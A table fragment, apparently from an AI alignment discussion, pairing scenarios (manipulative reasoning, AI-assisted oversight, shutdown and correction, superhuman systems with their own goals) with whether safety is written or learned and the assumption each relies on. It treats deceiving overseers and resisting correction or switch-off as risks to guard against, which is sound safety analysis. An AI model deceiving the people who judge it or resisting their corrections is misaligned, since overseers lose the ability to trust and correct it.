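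| Inspectors can detect thoughts about people but cannot tell honest ones from manipulative ones | Written | Tools for the easier inspection arrive in time, and the system has not learned from human text |
| People can follow the system's reasoning with help from AI | Learned | The AI helpers report flaws honestly and do not share the judge's blind spots |
| The system is somewhat more capable than people and confined to science | Written | It cannot learn enough about people to deceive them |
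| The system is far more capable than people and has goals of its own | Learned, but only if its training gave it the intended goal | Oversight worked while people could still judge the system |
| People may need to correct or switch off a system that acts in the world | Learned, if the system stays uncertain about what people want | It treats their decisions as evidence, and those decisions are usually sound |
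| The system will meet situations that its designers never tested | Written, if the system treats the objective as evidence of intent | The designers chose well in the situations they did test |
| Developers need the system's help to make later AI safe | Learned | Scientific and technical advances alone would not be enough |
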